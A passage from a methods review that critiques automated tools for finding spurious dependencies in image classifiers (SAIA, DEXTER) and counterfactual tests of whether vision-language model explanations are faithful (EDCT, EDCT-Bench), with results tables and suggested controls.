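Every difference goes in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the patterns aren't peculiar to generated images. The differences vary a lot in size, though. The gap for pedestrians doubled on real photographs, from 0.21 to 0.42, while the gap for a fifth finding, about wine glasses, shrank from 0.06 to 0.01.

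The photographs can't show that crosswalks themselves raise the score, because people on crosswalks may also tend to be nearer the camera, upright and unobstructed. A score of 0.07 is so low that the photographs without crosswalks may have shown people who were hard to see for other reasons. A more direct test would be to edit the stripes out of the crosswalk photographs, using a mask to keep the people unchanged.

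A lower score is also not necessarily an error. A detector reports an object if the score exceeds a threshold that the user sets, so a fall from 0.54 to 0.33 may not make it miss a pedestrian. CLIP can reasonably give "a picture of a teacher" a higher score when the image shows a classroom, because clothes and faces alone rarely reveal someone's job. Li and colleagues let users decide which dependencies are harmful.

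### Circular evidence

SAIA uses generated images to discover the attribute, check its own conclusion and calculate the predictiveness score, so a false association in the generator can go undetected at all three stages. Suppose the generator draws people on crosswalks large and centred, but other pedestrians small and far away. YOLOv8 would score the crosswalk images higher because of the people's size. The agent would name crosswalks as the attribute, the self-check would confirm the difference and the explanation would get a high predictiveness score.

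The self-check makes this more likely because its two sets of images aren't matched. The prompts in each set deliberately vary everything except the attribute, which helps show that a pattern is general but means the sets may also differ in other ways. The self-check also has no placebo edit like those Alavi used.

Li and colleagues tested how SAIA performs with a faulty image generator. In one experiment, they replaced half of the generator's prompts with empty text, so the images had nothing to do with the request. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials. In another, they used a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man, and changed "a person" in the prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the dependency every time but needed more rounds when most of the images showed men, because it had few images of women for comparison.

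These results are encouraging, but both faults, an unrelated scene and the absence of women, are fairly easy for an agent to see when it looks at the pictures. It is less likely to notice that the pedestrians in one set are slightly larger.

The planted dependencies are circular in a different way. A benchmark model that "relies on wooden benches" relies on whatever SigLIP recognises as a wooden bench. The planted attributes are therefore ones that a short phrase can describe and a vision-language model can recognise, which suits an agent built from similar models. Success on the benchmark shows that SAIA can find dependencies on attributes like these, but real classifiers may rely on textures or combinations of shapes that have no convenient name.

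All 130 models have a planted dependency, so the benchmark also can't measure how often SAIA would report one in a model that has none. SAIA's instructions tell it to "reveal biases in the classifier's behavior", which assumes there are some. Testing it on a few dozen models without planted dependencies would measure its false alarm rate.

Both teams warn about confirmation bias. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that people still had to catch it in MAIA's work, along with conclusions drawn from too few images. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors explain why SAIA did worse on reversed stereotypes. An agent whose language model associates aprons with women may test that association first and take longer to test the opposite.

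Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and an agent built on a current model would probably plan its experiments better. It would still need evidence from outside its own cycle of proposing and testing attributes. The simplest way to get it is to let the agent search freely, write down its final hypothesis, and then test that hypothesis unchanged on new pairs of edited photographs, made with a different generator and checked by a person.

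### Testing a model's own explanation

A vision-language model can supply the hypothesis itself, since a user can ask why it gave an answer. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, turned this into a test at Mercedes-Benz:

1. The model answers a question about a picture, then names the visual feature that led to its answer.
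2. A language model extracts this feature and writes an instruction to change it.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction.
4. The tested model answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer.
5. A language model acting as judge gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and one if the new explanation does.

The consistency score for an edit is the product of the two points, so it equals 1 only if both the answer and the explanation pass. In one example, a model's answer for a picture was "rugby", and its explanation was the oval ball. Neither changed after the editor replaced the ball with a round soccer ball, so the edit's score was 0.

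On 120 questions about everyday photographs, the average score ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 11B to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice of judge had a large effect. With the same editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the features and judged the answers, but 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did both. That difference is as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over the second-best model. Switching editors changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.03.

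This first version did not check whether the edit had worked. It also told the judge to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency, even though an answer can rest on several good reasons. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, removing the headlights shouldn't change the answer.

In EDCT-Bench, the 2026 successor, Ding and colleagues corrected both problems. The model's answer may now stay the same if the remaining evidence supports it and the explanation no longer mentions the removed feature. The benchmark has 300 questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about the positions of objects in space. Each test can change two features, one after the other.

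| Model | Answer fits the first edit | Explanation fits the first edit | Overall consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V | 67% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 55% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 51% | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 58% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 46% | 0.44 |

Every model's explanations failed more often than its answers. All six models did worst on the spatial questions, scoring between 0.22 and 0.43. Small differences in the ranking mean little because Gemini 2.5 Flash's score had a standard deviation of 0.036 across five runs of the full benchmark, larger than its lead over GLM-4.6V.

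### Checking the edit and the judge

The automatic check for changes inside and outside the object's outline first aligns the two versions so that a slight shift of the whole scene doesn't count as a change. It measures where the picture changed but not what it changed into, so a rugby ball that turned from brown to white and stayed oval could pass.

Such cases don't seem common. Ding and colleagues had two people judge whether 128 edits were valid. The automatic check agreed with one on 90% of the edits and with the other on 95%, while the two people agreed with each other on 87%.

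The judge also agreed well with people. Two people agreed on 88 of the 100 edits they could both score, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those 88. But the judge sees only the edit instruction, not the edited picture. If an edit was meant to change the shape of an oval ball but left it oval, a model that correctly calls it oval will fail. A useful control would be to show the model the original photograph again and tell the judge it had been edited. Almost every case should then fail, and any that passed would show how lenient the judge is.

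A low score may mean that the model predicted "rugby" for other reasons and then generated an explanation that doesn't reflect them, or that it used the ball's shape but misidentified it. The explanation can't be trusted in either case, but the remedies differ. Asking the model "What shape is the ball?" would help distinguish the two cases.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The test also covers only the features in the model's explanation. Suppose a model labels a fly as a bee because of the flower in the image, but outputs the striped body as its explanation. Removing the stripes could show that the explanation is false, but a tester would need another source of hypotheses to find that the flower caused the error.

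In a small experiment, Ding and colleagues measured errors directly. They edited driving pictures to change a vehicle's number of axles, then asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count the axles. Its accuracy was 69.0% on the originals and 34.5% on the edited versions. They describe 48 samples, but the percentages match 20 and 10 correct answers out of 29, so the estimate is rough. Without a null edit, it is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the unusual number of axles and how much from the editing.

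### Searching for prompts that raise the score

*DEXTER* (2025) needs no photographs. It searches for words that make a text-to-image model produce pictures that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. The search starts from a sentence with gaps, such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...". BERT, an older language model, fills the gaps, and Stable Diffusion draws the result. *DEXTER* then uses the classifier's score to adjust a list of numbers that steers BERT's choice of words. The search takes about ten minutes per class and requires access to the classifier's internals.

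Next, GPT-4o mini captions 50 images that the classifier assigned to the class, and a second copy turns the captions into a report on possible biases. The search can find real dependencies. For a classifier trained mostly on land birds in front of land and water birds in front of water, the search linked land birds to "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", which describe the setting rather than the bird.

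*DEXTER* also shows that these words are useful for repairing the classifier. The researchers used them to sort the training photographs into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% after the same kind of retraining with the true groups.

Still, the search only generates hypotheses, because it keeps the words that raise the score and never compares matched pictures with and without one attribute. The written reports also make claims that the evidence doesn't support. For example, the researchers planted a bias towards men in a classifier of people aged 20 to 29. The report on that classifier mentioned a slight overrepresentation of men, but it also listed supposed biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not planted and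 did not test.

The test in *DEXTER* is in the appendix. For 30 ImageNet classes, it compares 100 images from a plain prompt, such as "a snorkel mask", with 100 from a prompt that adds cues from the report, such as "a snorkel mask with young individuals and sharks". The classifier recognised the class in 64.7% of the plain images and 81.1% of the images with cues, a rise of 16.3 points (95% interval 7.4 to 25.2). Recognition improved for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven that were already at 100%, and fell for three.

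Chance can't explain this pattern, but mistakes by the image generator might, and nobody checked whether the plain images showed the right object. The prompt "a picture of a puck" led to no correct answers, and adding ice hockey raised accuracy to 79%. Without hockey, Stable Diffusion may not have drawn a hockey puck. "A picture of a space bar", which scored 6%, could easily produce a bar in outer space instead of part of a keyboard.

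The cues also raise recognition of the correct class, so the test doesn't directly show what causes mistakes. For the snorkel, a better test would keep only images with a visible snorkel mask and change one thing at a time, comparing young people with older people, and sharks with other fish. It should also include prompts with an irrelevant phrase of the same length, because longer prompts may produce clearer pictures whatever the added words are.
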